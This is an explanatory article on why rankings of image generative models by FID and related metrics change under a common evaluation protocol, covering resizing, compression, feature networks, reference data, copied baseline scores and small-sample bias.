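# Why re-evaluating published generative models under a common protocol often changes their rankings

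## What does a generative model's score measure, and when are two scores comparable?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs, sentences or molecules, and produces new examples of the same kind. A paper that introduces such a model usually includes a table ranking it against earlier models, called baselines, by a numerical score. For images, the usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. The baselines' scores often come from older papers, whose authors may have computed them differently. When someone later scores all the models the same way, the gaps between their scores tend to shrink, and sometimes the order changes.

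Most image generators belong to one of three families. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Diffusion models and the closely related flow models start from pure noise and remove it over many steps. Autoregressive models build an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it, much as language models produce text.

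### No answer key

An image classifier is simple to score because people have already labelled the test photographs, and the score is the share of labels it gets right. A generator has no comparable list of correct answers, since millions of different pictures would be acceptable images of a golden retriever. The set of outputs also matters as much as any single one, because a generator that produced the same excellent dog every time would be a poor one.

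The textbook substitute is likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real examples held back from its training. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) points out that likelihood cannot be computed explicitly for GANs. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that even when it can be computed, it is a poor guide to how a model's outputs look. If a very good image model is altered so that 99% of its outputs are white noise, the probability it assigns to a real image falls by at most a factor of 100, which lowers its log-likelihood by at most about 4.61 units. Models of 32-by-32-pixel images can differ by thousands of units, so the altered model would keep its rank despite producing mostly noise. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces flawless pictures but has a very low likelihood on new ones.

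Theis and colleagues also showed that a score can rank models wrongly even when every model takes the same test. Researchers at the time often estimated a model's likelihood by drawing samples from it and smoothing them into a density, a method known as the Parzen window estimate. On a standard set of handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243 by this method, while a simple model based on k-means clustering scored 313, and higher scores were supposed to be better.

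### What FID computes

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed comparing a whole set of generated images with a whole set of real ones. Both sets go through the Inception network, a classifier that learned to label photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The last pooling layer of that network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, which respond to visual content more than to individual pixels. For each set one then computes the average feature vector and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. FID is the distance between the two summaries:

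$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those for the real ones. The first term is the squared distance between the means, which grows when the generated images differ systematically from the real ones. The second term measures the difference in spread and is zero when the two covariances are equal. In it, $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power of one half is a matrix square root. The sum of the two terms is the squared Fréchet distance (also called the Wasserstein-2 distance) between two Gaussian distributions in 2,048 dimensions.

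With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 10 and standard deviation 3 on that feature. A generator whose images have mean 12 and standard deviation 2 has an FID of (12 − 10)² + (3 − 2)² = 5. A generator with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 has a better FID, (10 − 10)² + (3 − 1)² = 4, even though its standard deviation is only a third of the real images'. If half of a generator's images have the value 7 and the other half 13, their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 3, so the FID is zero even if no real image has either value.

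FID combines realism and variety into one number, a drawback Borji (2021) notes in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, a review of such scores. FID also uses only the mean and covariance of the features, and it does not detect copying. Lucic and colleagues observe that a program that stored the training images and replayed them would score perfectly.

FID came to be preferred over an older measure, the Inception Score, which is high when the Inception network labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Inception Score's calculation doesn't use real images. Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and other distortions, and found that FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated or stayed flat. In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues ran a similar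 test, found that the Inception Score tracked the damage better than Heusel and colleagues had reported, and suspected that the result depends on small details of the evaluation. They proposed an alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same kind of features using a different measure of distance. Unlike FID, KID has an unbiased estimator, which means that at any sample size, the average estimate over repeated draws equals the true value.

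### From trained weights to a table entry

The formula leaves many choices unspecified. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (Martorella, Galashov and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet for iDDM, a diffusion model designed to work with few steps. That one score depends on many such choices, made between training the network and reporting the result.

Training continually changes a network's weights, so the first choice is which checkpoint, or saved set of weights, to evaluate. Martorella and colleagues trained for a million steps and evaluated a running average of the weights, and the length of that average is also a setting. The score also depends on when the weights are saved. Heusel and colleagues ended training when the FID of the best models stopped falling, because for some models it later began to rise.

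A score also depends on the generation settings. The number of sampling steps is how many times the network runs to produce one image. The 2.38 was obtained with 50 steps; the same weights give 4.48 with 4. With classifier-free guidance, the sampler computes two predictions at each step, one with the class label and one without it, and exaggerates the difference by a chosen factor. This pushes images towards their class but usually makes them less varied. Martorella and colleagues tried every factor from 1.0 to 6.0 in increments of 0.1 and kept the best, so each published score is the best of 51. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidance lowers the FID of SiT, a well-known flow model, from 8.61 to 2.06.

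Evaluators must also decide how many images to generate from each class. Class-balanced sampling produces exactly 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Another convention draws 50,000 labels at random, so one class may get 40 images and another 60. Zheng and colleagues scored several models both ways, and balancing lowered the FID of every one. They tentatively suggest that a balanced set resembles the real one more closely because 895 of the 1,000 classes contain exactly 1,300 training images.

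Both conventions yield 50,000 images, the usual number of samples. The number has to match between models because FID changes with it. The evaluator may then save the images in a compressed format, and resizes them to fit the Inception network. Compression and resizing both alter the pixels, and therefore the features.

The feature network must be the same, down to the layer. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) uses an earlier Inception layer with 192 features for small medical images, and warns that the resulting values are not comparable with standard FID. Finally, the reference statistics, which are the stored mean and covariance of the real images, must also match. Martorella and colleagues use the full ImageNet training set, while *Exploring Transformer Backbones for Image Diffusion Models* (2022) uses the validation set, but a reader would see "FID on ImageNet"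 in both papers' tables.

The evaluation protocol is everything from the checkpoint to the reference data. An FID describes a model under a specific protocol, so two FIDs are comparable when their protocols match.

Correcting for a mismatch afterwards can give a different ranking from a matched test, as happened in *MorphGen* (2025), which presents a generator of microscope images of cells. MorphGen had an FID of 205.5 against its own reference data, while a baseline, CellFlux, had 168.8 against different data with different preprocessing. Comparing real images with other real images gave 144.7 in the first pipeline and 80.7 in the second, which exposed the mismatch. Dividing each model's score by its pipeline's real-to-real figure put MorphGen ahead, with a ratio of 1.42 against 2.09 for CellFlux. But when the researchers evaluated MorphGen on CellFlux's reference data, its ratio was 2.26,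 about 8% worse than CellFlux's.

### Copied scores

Recomputing a baseline's score requires its weights, working code and machine time, and sometimes a new training run. Lucic and colleagues estimated that reproducing their comparison of GANs would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor. So authors often use a copied score, which is one taken from the baseline's own paper without being recomputed.

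Martorella and colleagues are open about doing this. An appendix table lists the FIDs of 16 other methods "as reported in the respective publications", and they ask readers to treat it as context, not as a controlled comparison. The figure for one model, iCT, came second-hand from another group's paper.

Two rows of the copied table illustrate the warning. SiT is listed with an FID of 2.06, computed with random class labels. The model of Zheng and colleagues, a diffusion model built on what they call a representation autoencoder (RAE), is listed with 1.13, computed with balanced labels. Zheng and colleagues had published the missing scores, which are 1.95 for SiT with balanced labels and 1.28 for RAE with random ones. The gap is 0.93 in the table, but 0.82 when both models use balanced labels and 0.78 when both use random labels. The difference in label sampling therefore accounts for about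 12% to 16% of RAE's apparent lead. RAE stays well ahead either way, as expected when the gap is much larger than the effect of the mismatch.

A single row of a results table can mix copied and recomputed scores. In their main large-scale comparison, Martorella and colleagues marked copied scores with an asterisk and produced the rest by running the official checkpoints. For IMM, a few-step model, they recomputed the scores at 50 and 16 steps but copied those at 8 and 4 steps. Anyone using that row to see how IMM performs with fewer steps is therefore comparing scores from two different sources.

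### When the order changes

Suppose model A has a better (lower) FID than model B by a gap $g$, and a change of protocol shifts A's score by $d_A$ and B's by $d_B$. The new gap is $g + d_B - d_A$. Equal shifts leave the order unchanged, however large they are. The order reverses only when $d_A - d_B$ is larger than $g$.

Suppose that moving from protocol P to protocol Q lowers the FID of models A and B by 0.5 each, while moving from P to protocol R lowers A's by 0.1 and B's by 0.6.

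| | Protocol P | Protocol Q | Protocol R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Model B (invented) | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Suppose the paper introducing B reports B's score under Q but copies A's score from an older paper that used P. Its table shows 2.7 for B and 3.0 for A, so B appears to win by 0.3. Yet A is ahead by 0.2 under both P and Q. Q gives both models scores 0.5 lower than P does, but only B's score in the table includes that shift. Scoring both models with P, or both with Q, gives the correct order.

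Model A leads by 0.2 when both models are evaluated under protocol P, but B leads by 0.3 when both are evaluated under R. A common protocol removes differences in evaluation conditions between rows, but it can still affect each model differently, so evaluators need other reasons to choose P or R.

The ranking of two models can depend on the number of sampling steps. Martorella and colleagues ran the official checkpoint of a model called MFM alongside their own model, iDDM. At 8 steps MFM scored better, with 2.19 against 3.04 (lower is better), but at 50 steps it scored much worse, with 5.74 against 2.38. A table at either setting would have been consistent, because both models used the same number of steps. Sample size can also change the ranking, since the error it introduces into FID can differ between models, as Bińkowski and colleagues showed.

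The way labels are drawn can also reverse a ranking, though the differences are much smaller. Zheng and colleagues report that with random labels, an earlier diffusion model called REPA-E has an FID of 1.26 and RAE has 1.28. With balanced labels, REPA-E has 1.15 and RAE has 1.13. Balancing lowered RAE's score by 0.15 and REPA-E's by only 0.11, which was enough to reverse their order. Neither order is strong evidence that one model is better, though. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same model repeatedly with different random draws and found that its FID varied with a standard deviation of about 1.3% of the mean. If that carries over to these models, each score would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.016 from training alone, close to the 0.02 gap between them.

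### Re-scoring, re-sampling and retraining

A re-evaluation can uncover more if it starts earlier in the process that produces a score. Re-scoring, which applies new metric code to existing images, starts latest and takes the least compute. It can show the effect of resizing, the feature network or the reference statistics, but not whether the original authors chose an unusually favourable guidance factor, because the images were already generated with that factor.

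Re-sampling means generating new images from the trained weights, so that every model can be evaluated with the same rules for sampling steps, guidance and class labels. Repeating it with different sampling seeds (the random draws that decide which images come out) gives the score an error bar, but re-sampling one checkpoint can't measure how much the score varies between training runs. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of one SiT model and sampled each copy ten times, which gave 250 FIDs with an average of about 34.7. The standard deviation was 0.137 within a single trained copy and 0.438 between copies, or 3.2 times as much.

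Retraining a model from its recipe is the only option that can show whether a better score comes from a better method or from a luckier run, more tuning or longer training. It also takes the most resources, and whoever does it has to make many decisions.

Re-sampling from published checkpoints and retraining from scratch can rank two methods differently without either being wrong. When Martorella and colleagues sampled from the official IMM checkpoint at 50 steps, IMM scored better than their iDDM (1.82 against 2.38, where lower is better). When they retrained both methods from scratch as smaller networks, with 400,000 training steps each, iDDM scored better (4.57 against 7.57). The official IMM checkpoint had gone through 3,840 passes over the training data, against 200 for iDDM. The first comparison is more useful for choosing a model to download, and the second for judging which recipe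 does more with a small training budget, although iDDM's own developers ran it. They searched again for good settings for the rival methods, which is more than many papers do, but a recipe designed for very long training may still look weak after a short run. Neither comparison shows which method would lead if both were trained for as long as the official IMM checkpoint.

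## How can two programs for the same metric give different scores?

Two programs can implement the FID formula correctly and still give different scores for the same folder of images, because the formula is only the last step. A program must first open the files, resize every image to the 299 by 299 pixels that the Inception network expects, run its copy of the network, and load the statistics of the real images. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) measured how much resizing and file formats alone can change the score.

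### Why shrinking an image requires a blur

Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 pixels across to 256 replaces each block of 16 pixels with one. The crudest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15, which causes aliasing. A strand of hair can disappear if the kept pixels miss it, smooth edges turn jagged, and regular textures can turn into coarse patterns that weren't in the photograph.

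The remedy is to blur the image before discarding pixels, by making each new pixel a weighted average of the old pixels around it. The weights form a filter, which must widen as the reduction factor grows because each new pixel then represents a larger area of the original image.

When a row of pixels repeating white, black, black, white is shrunk by a factor of 4, the result depends on the width of the resizing filter. A bilinear filter uses weights that fall linearly with distance. If the filter widens in proportion to the shrinkage, it covers eight old pixels for each new one, with weights of 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3 and 1 (out of 32). Every new pixel is then mid-grey, the correct average for a row that is half black and half white. A bilinear filter of fixed width covers only the middle two pixels of each group of four, which are both black, so the whole row turns black, or white if the stripes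 are shifted by two pixels.

PIL, a standard Python image library, widens its filters when it shrinks an image. The usual FID programs instead used resizing functions from TensorFlow and PyTorch, two frameworks for building neural networks, which kept the filter at a fixed width by default. Each pixel of the 299-pixel result then depends on at most four pixels of the original, so about two-thirds of the pixels in a 1,024-pixel portrait have no influence. In Parmar and colleagues' examples, hair and glasses come out noisier.

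### Identical faces, 4.3 points apart

Parmar and colleagues took real photographs from FFHQ, a standard collection of 1,024-pixel portraits. They made two 299-pixel versions of each, one with PIL's bicubic filter and one with another function, and computed the FID between the two sets. Both sets came from the same photographs, so the score should have been close to zero, but it was about 4.3 with the TensorFlow and PyTorch functions.

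They then scored StyleGAN2, a GAN for faces, in two tests. In the first, they changed the resizing function only for the generated images and kept PIL-bicubic for the real ones. In the second, they used the same function for both.

| Resizing function | Real faces against the same faces resized with PIL-bicubic | StyleGAN2, function changed on the generated side only | StyleGAN2, same function on both sides |
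|---|---|---|---|
| PIL-bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL-bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow-bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch-bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no filter | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

A mismatch like the one in the third column can easily happen by accident if one group publishes reference statistics computed with PIL and another group downloads them but processes its own images with PyTorch. The mistake adds 4.47 to StyleGAN2's score, while recent methods on FFHQ typically differed by less than 1. Using the PyTorch function for both sets of images changes the score by only 0.23.

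In the last column, the functions that cause aliasing give *better* scores. The improvement is larger on MetFaces, a small collection of faces from artworks, where the score falls from 65.32 with PIL-bicubic to 57.46 with PyTorch. Parmar and colleagues take this as a sign that proper filtering preserves more of the original, which lets FID detect differences that aliasing hides. A lower score is therefore not a reason to prefer the program that produced it.

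### Compressed files

The PNG format stores every pixel exactly, while JPEG saves space by discarding information that people barely notice. JPEG keeps colour at a lower resolution than brightness, splits the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. A quality setting from 0 to 100 controls how heavily it rounds, and JPEG loses some information even at 100.

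Parmar and colleagues saved real FFHQ portraits at 256 pixels as JPEGs of quality 75, PIL's default, and compared them with PNG copies. The FID between the two sets was about 21, roughly seven times StyleGAN2's score, even though the images look the same. The effect is smaller for larger images, because shrinking them to 299 pixels removes some of the compression artifacts. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, which saving as PNG also requires, changed FID by less than 0.01.

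For a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, whose photographs came as PNGs, compressing the generated images only made the score worse. Compression improved the score for a StyleGAN2 trained on LSUN Church, a collection of photographs of church exteriors. The creators of LSUN Church had saved the photographs as JPEGs of quality 75, so the real images contain traces of compression, which the model reproduced only in part. Its images had an FID of 4.00 as PNGs. When Parmar and colleagues compressed the same images at quality 87, their compression traces became more like those in the real images, and the FID fell to 3.48, a 13% improvement with no change to the generator. The best setting was 87 rather than 75, which suggests that the network had already learned some of the compression pattern.

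Compressing both the real and the generated images may do little harm to a ranking. *Images as Weight Matrices* (2022) first stored both sets of 64-pixel images as JPEGs, which are quicker to save during training, and later scored its best checkpoints again with PNGs. All the FIDs rose, including those of the baselines, but the general trend stayed the same.

### When the code changes the winner

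Researchers often shrink a dataset before training to reduce computation, and the resizing function they use also affects the score. Parmar and colleagues reduced FFHQ from 1,024 to 256 pixels with four different functions and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. They used PIL-bicubic for every evaluation. The average FID was 4.82 for the data shrunk without any filter, 5.08 for TensorFlow's function, 5.13 for PyTorch's and 6.21 for PIL-bicubic. The standard deviations were between 0.09 and 0.23, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the gap between the lowest and highest averages.

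The most carefully prepared data gave the worst score. Parmar and colleagues suggest that properly shrunk photographs retain more detail and are therefore harder to imitate. Two papers could both report "StyleGAN2 on FFHQ at 256 pixels" and differ by 1.4 points only because they shrank the photographs differently. New metric code can't remove this difference because the two generators have learned to imitate different images, so one of them would need retraining.

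Parmar and colleagues tested whether the choice of resizing code could affect decisions by plotting one version of FID against the other. They plotted successive checkpoints of MUNIT, a network that turns photographs of horses into zebras, and several variants of StyleGAN2 trained on only 2,000 faces. In both plots, some changes that lowered one version of the score raised the other. A researcher who picks the checkpoint or method with the lowest FID may therefore choose differently depending on the resizing code.

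In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) trained six models on artificial 32-pixel images and saved checkpoints throughout training. They ranked the checkpoints with both ordinary FID and Clean FID, the corrected procedure that Parmar and colleagues recommend. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orders, so about one pair of checkpoints in 15 changed places. Many of the pairs were similar in quality, so the rate would probably be lower for models that differ more.

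The images in that experiment were smaller than 299 pixels, so the programs had to enlarge them, which means aliasing from shrinking can't be the cause. A likely cause, according to the documentation of torch-fidelity, a PyTorch package for computing image metrics, is that programs align the corners of the old and new pixel grids differently. The effect grows when a 32-pixel image is enlarged to 299 pixels.

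The project page for Parmar and colleagues' clean-fid software, *FID calculation in PyTorch with proper image resizing and quantization steps*, has a leaderboard with scores from both the old and new code. Eight methods trained on the full FFHQ set at 256 pixels rank in the same order under both. At 1,024 pixels, two early configurations from the StyleGAN2 project change places, but their scores differ by only 0.05 under the old code and 0.01 under the new, which is close to the sampling error.

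A larger reversal occurred in the task of turning horses into zebras. The copied scores, where lower is better, put MUNIT ahead of DRIT by 133.8 to 140.0, but in the new evaluation DRIT leads by 99.56 to 120.48. The maintainers had also retrained both models, saved the outputs as PNGs instead of JPEGs, and changed the resizing code. The reversal shows that the copied ranking was fragile, but not which of the three changes was responsible.

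### More than one Inception network

"Inception-v3" is a network design, and separate training runs of it produce different weights. According to a note on the download page of pytorch-fid, a popular PyTorch program (*FID Inception weights*), the original FID code uses weights from a file dated 5 December 2015, whereas PyTorch's own Inception model comes from one dated 1 March 2016. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) lists a third file, dated 28 August 2016, as the traditional choice for FID.

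*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) scored the same StyleGAN2 generators with two of these networks. On FFHQ, the FID was 5.30 with TensorFlow's weights and 3.69 with PyTorch's. On LSUN Cat, a set of cat photographs, it was 8.25 and 6.64. The PyTorch network lowered the score by 1.61 on both datasets, while repeated evaluations with different random seeds had standard deviations of 0.05 or less. In a table that mixes the two networks, a shift of that size could make an ordinary model look like the best one available, so the paper recommends the official TensorFlow network.

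These differences have little to do with how well the networks classify images. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) reports a similar test of the Inception Score with Keras and Torch versions of the network, which classified ImageNet photographs almost equally well. For the same 50,000 real images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles, one version gave a score 11.5% higher than the other. For 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the difference was 3.5%.

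Moving the calculation to another framework is much less of a problem if the original Inception weights move with it, and pytorch-fid provides a converted copy. For the same model, *ContraGAN* (2020) reports FIDs of 10.308 with the TensorFlow code and 10.304 with a PyTorch version on CIFAR-10, and 26.924 and 27.131 on Tiny ImageNet. However, a footnote in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019) reports that pytorch-fid sometimes gave different values from the TensorFlow code, and attributes this at least partly to subtle differences between the Inception models.

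### Which real images?

Even with identical code, two evaluators may compare their generated images with different real ones. In *StudioGAN*, a software library and benchmark for GANs, Kang, Shin and Park (2022) found that many GAN papers don't say whether their reference statistics come from the training, validation or test images. For CIFAR-10, clean-fid supplies statistics for both the 50,000 training images and the 10,000 test images. Its leaderboard for that dataset uses the test images. Six of the eight entries list no previously published score, because the original papers used the training images and five times as many samples.

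The number of real images also affects the score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored StyleGAN2 against 50,000 real images and then against the whole dataset, using 50,000 generated images each time. FID fell from 5.30 to 5.14 on FFHQ and from 8.25 to 7.83 on LSUN Cat. These changes are much smaller than the effect of switching networks, but they are several times the variation between repeated evaluations.

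Cropping is another choice, since rectangular photographs have to be made square. *Koopman Observers for Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) shrank ImageNet photographs until the shorter side was 74 pixels and kept the central 64 by 64. It also used only ten of the 1,000 classes, with 13,000 reference images in all, and states that this isn't the standard ImageNet evaluation. Without that statement, a reader could easily compare its FIDs with scores for the full dataset.

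Changing the reference dataset can even change which setting of a generator scores best. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with between 15 and 50 sampling steps and compared its outputs with six sets of real images. More steps generally improved the images' ImageReward scores, which estimate how much people would like a picture. FID also improved with either of two face datasets as the reference, but it got worse with three more varied datasets, COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet.

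According to Lee and Pak, a varied reference set makes FID depend more on how much of the real variety the generator covers, and extra steps can reduce that coverage while making each picture better. They found the same dependence on the dataset with KID and with features from another network. However, the prompts and the number of images also changed with the dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference statistics. Six datasets are also few for drawing a general rule about which datasets behave in which way.

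### What shared software settles

The two best-known general packages handle inconsistent code in opposite ways. Clean-fid corrects the resizing by using PIL's bicubic filter everywhere, and it includes reference statistics for common datasets, labelled with the split and number of images. Torch-fidelity copies TensorFlow's resizing and uses the original Inception weights, on the grounds that these quirks have become part of the metric and anyone comparing with published scores has to reproduce them. In tests on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, torch-fidelity's FID matched the original code's to about one part in a million.

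Either package can rank models consistently, but mixing old and corrected scores can reverse the ranking. Clean-fid's leaderboard has an example from CIFAR-100, a set of 32-pixel photographs of 100 kinds of object. It lists two versions of StyleGAN2 whose developers altered the training images differently. One used DiffAugment, and the other used only mirroring.

| StyleGAN2 on CIFAR-100 | FID reported with the old code | FID with clean-fid |
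|---|---|---|
| With DiffAugment | 15.22 | 16.80 |
| With mirror images only | 16.54 | 18.44 |

The DiffAugment version leads by 1.32 with the old code and by 1.64 with clean-fid. But someone who scored it with clean-fid and copied the other model's published score would compare 16.80 with 16.54 and conclude that mirror images alone worked better. To avoid this, clean-fid includes two compatibility modes that reproduce the older PyTorch and TensorFlow scores almost exactly.

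Kang and colleagues accept clean-fid's use of PIL for resizing but dispute its choice of filter, which they argue should suit the feature network. They resized real ImageNet photographs in several ways and measured how often Inception classified them correctly. Starting from 128-pixel images, its accuracy was 72.03% with the bilinear filter and 71.84% with the bicubic one. Starting from 256-pixel images, the bicubic filter was slightly ahead, by 78.26% to 78.11%. These margins are too small to show which filter is better, and the choice hardly affects FID comparisons as long as everyone uses the same one. In Parmar and colleagues' tests, switching from bicubic to bilinear changed StyleGAN2's FID by 0.01 when they switched the filter for both real and generated images, and by 1.05 when they switched it only for generated images.

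For ImageNet, many researchers use a third tool, the evaluation suite that Dhariwal and Nichol released in 2021 with their diffusion model ADM. It supplies a feature network and a stored mean and covariance for the real images, so users don't have to prepare their own reference data. According to *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026), the suite also contains features from 10,000 real images, which it uses to compute precision and recall but not FID. Precision measures how often generated images resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover.

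*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) and *No Channels Left Behind* (2026) all use this suite for ImageNet. Martorella and colleagues also follow the ADM protocol for the scores they compute themselves. Papers on smaller images agree less on which program to use. *Koopman Observers* uses torch-fidelity, while *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) uses pytorch-fid for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with the 10,000 test images of each dataset as the reference. Even two FIDs from the same paper may not share a protocol, since the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores in *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* come from different copies of the Inception network.

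None of these tools controls how someone trained the model or generated the images. If a folder contains JPEGs, clean-fid can resize them properly but can't restore what compression removed. A package's name also doesn't fully specify a score. According to its package page, *High-fidelity performance metrics for generative models in PyTorch*, torch-fidelity now supports several feature networks besides Inception, so a paper also has to state which one it used.

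Reference statistics are still scattered across projects. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) uses statistics from the repositories of three earlier models, with two different sources for CIFAR-10 depending on the model being compared. The researchers found no published statistics for four other image sets, so they rebuilt them from the training data, following an earlier paper's preparation code. One of the four is a 256-pixel version of FFHQ with 60,000 portraits, while the 64-pixel version used elsewhere in the 2026 paper has 70,000.

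## Why can the number of samples decide which model wins?

Two evaluators can use the same code and reference statistics and still get different FIDs for a model if one of them generates more images. Part of the difference is noise, because each batch of images is a random draw. But FID from a limited sample is also too high on average, by an amount that depends on the number of images. Repeating the test with new batches of the same size doesn't remove this bias.

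The bias in FID is easy to see when both sets of images are real photographs. Bińkowski and colleagues computed the FID between the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10. These come from the same source, so their FID should be about zero. With 10,000 photographs from each set, it was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew, yet its standard deviation was below 0.5. Lucic and colleagues got 5.19 in a similar test on CIFAR-10 and between 1.25 and 2.60 on three other datasets, again with little variation between draws.

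### How noise turns into bias

A perfect generator has a true FID of zero, and FID can't be negative, so any random mismatch between its sample and the real images can only raise the score. For an imperfect generator, random errors can push the score up or down, but they don't cancel out. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) explains why with a Taylor expansion.

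Suppose a program averages some quantity over $N$ images and then applies a function $G$ to the result. Call the true average $I$ and the random error $\xi$, so that the program works with $I + \xi$. The error is zero on average, and its variance is $C/N$, where $C$ measures how much the quantity varies from image to image. For small errors,

$$G(I+\xi) \approx G(I) + \xi\,G'(I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^2\,G''(I)$$

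Now average this over many samples of $N$ images. The term with $\xi$ disappears, since positive and negative errors balance. The term with $\xi^2$ stays, because a square is never negative, and the average of $\xi^2$ is $C/N$. The expected score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G(I+\xi)\right] \approx G(I) + \frac{K}{N}, \qquad K = \tfrac{1}{2}\,C\,G''(I)$$

with further terms that shrink like $1/N^2$. Doubling the number of images halves the bias. The constant $K$ depends on how much the generator's images vary, so it can differ between models.

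The first part of FID, the squared difference between two means, is a simple case. For a single feature, its second derivative is 2, so $K$ is the variance of that feature. If the variance is 4, a sample of 100 images makes the squared difference too large by 4/100 = 0.04 on average. For a less varied generator with a variance of 1, the excess is 0.01.

FID uses 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct entries of the covariance matrix. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that, for normally distributed features, the bias can grow with the square of the number of features. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of features, provided there are many more images than features, so FID can vary very little between samples and still be wrong.

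The Inception Score is also biased, but in the opposite direction. It measures the variety of a model's labels by the entropy of the average label distribution, which is highest when all labels are equally common. If a generator produces cats and dogs equally often, a sample of 100 images might still contain 53 cats and 47 dogs, and any such imbalance makes the generator look less varied than it is. Chong and Forsyth show that the Inception Score is therefore too low on average, by an amount that again depends on the generator. Since a higher Inception Score is better, small samples make models look worse under both metrics.

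### A worse generator with a better expected score

Bińkowski and colleagues worked out an exact example with one feature. The real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on it, and so do the images of a perfect generator. A second generator has the right mean, but its standard deviation is $1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of generated images in the test. With unlimited real images, the expected FID of a generator with standard deviation $\sigma$ is

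$$\frac{m+1}{m}\,\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\,d_m\,\sigma$$

The factor $d_m$ is slightly below 1, because a standard deviation estimated from a sample is a little too small on average.

Suppose $m = 10$, so $d_m$ is about 0.973, and the second generator has a standard deviation of 0.9 and a true FID of 0.01. The perfect generator's expected score is 1.1 + 1 − 1.945 = 0.155, while the second generator's is 0.891 + 1 − 1.751 = 0.140. The worse generator gets the lower, and so better, expected score because its images vary less. This makes its bias 0.025 smaller than the perfect generator's, which outweighs the true gap of 0.01. With 25 or more samples, the expected scores of the same two generators are in the right order.

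Real evaluations use far more than ten images and one feature, so Bińkowski and colleagues also built an example at the scale of real FID evaluations. They drew 2,048 artificial features from normal distributions and replaced negative values with zero, since Inception features are never negative. They could calculate the true distances from the real distribution and compare them with estimates from samples.

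| | True FID | Average estimate, 50,000 samples | Average estimate, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First artificial model | 1123.0 | 1133.7 | 1128.0 |
| Second artificial model | 1114.8 | 1136.2 | 1126.4 |

The second model is truly better by 8.2. But with 50,000 samples, its bias is 21.4 and the first model's is 10.7, so the first model appears to lead by 2.5. Doubling the sample roughly halves both biases, and the second model moves ahead. In 100 trials at each size, the order was always wrong with 50,000 samples and always right with 100,000.

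Error bars would not have revealed the bias. The standard deviations at 50,000 samples were 0.2 and 0.5, so a lead of 2.5 looks decisive. But they measure only how much the score would change with another 50,000 samples, and that score would have the same bias. More trials would give a more precise estimate of the average score without reducing its bias.

The example shows that a realistic sample size can reliably reverse a ranking, but not that this is common. Its FIDs were above 1,000, far worse than any modern image generator's, and the true gap was less than 1% of the score.

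### Trained models whose order changes

Chong and Forsyth looked for the same effect in trained generators. They computed FID at many sample sizes for four GANs (DCGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN) and plotted it against $1/N$. The points fell close to straight lines, as the expansion predicts, and the slope of each line is that model's $K$. The slopes differed a lot, though some of that may come from the data, since the models produced different kinds of images, from faces to ImageNet classes.

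A comparison of two DCGANs with identical architectures, which differed only in being trained independently, avoids this problem. One had the better FID at one sample size, the other did at another, and in between they were about equal. Chong and Forsyth concluded that no comparison of FIDs at a fixed number of samples is reliable.

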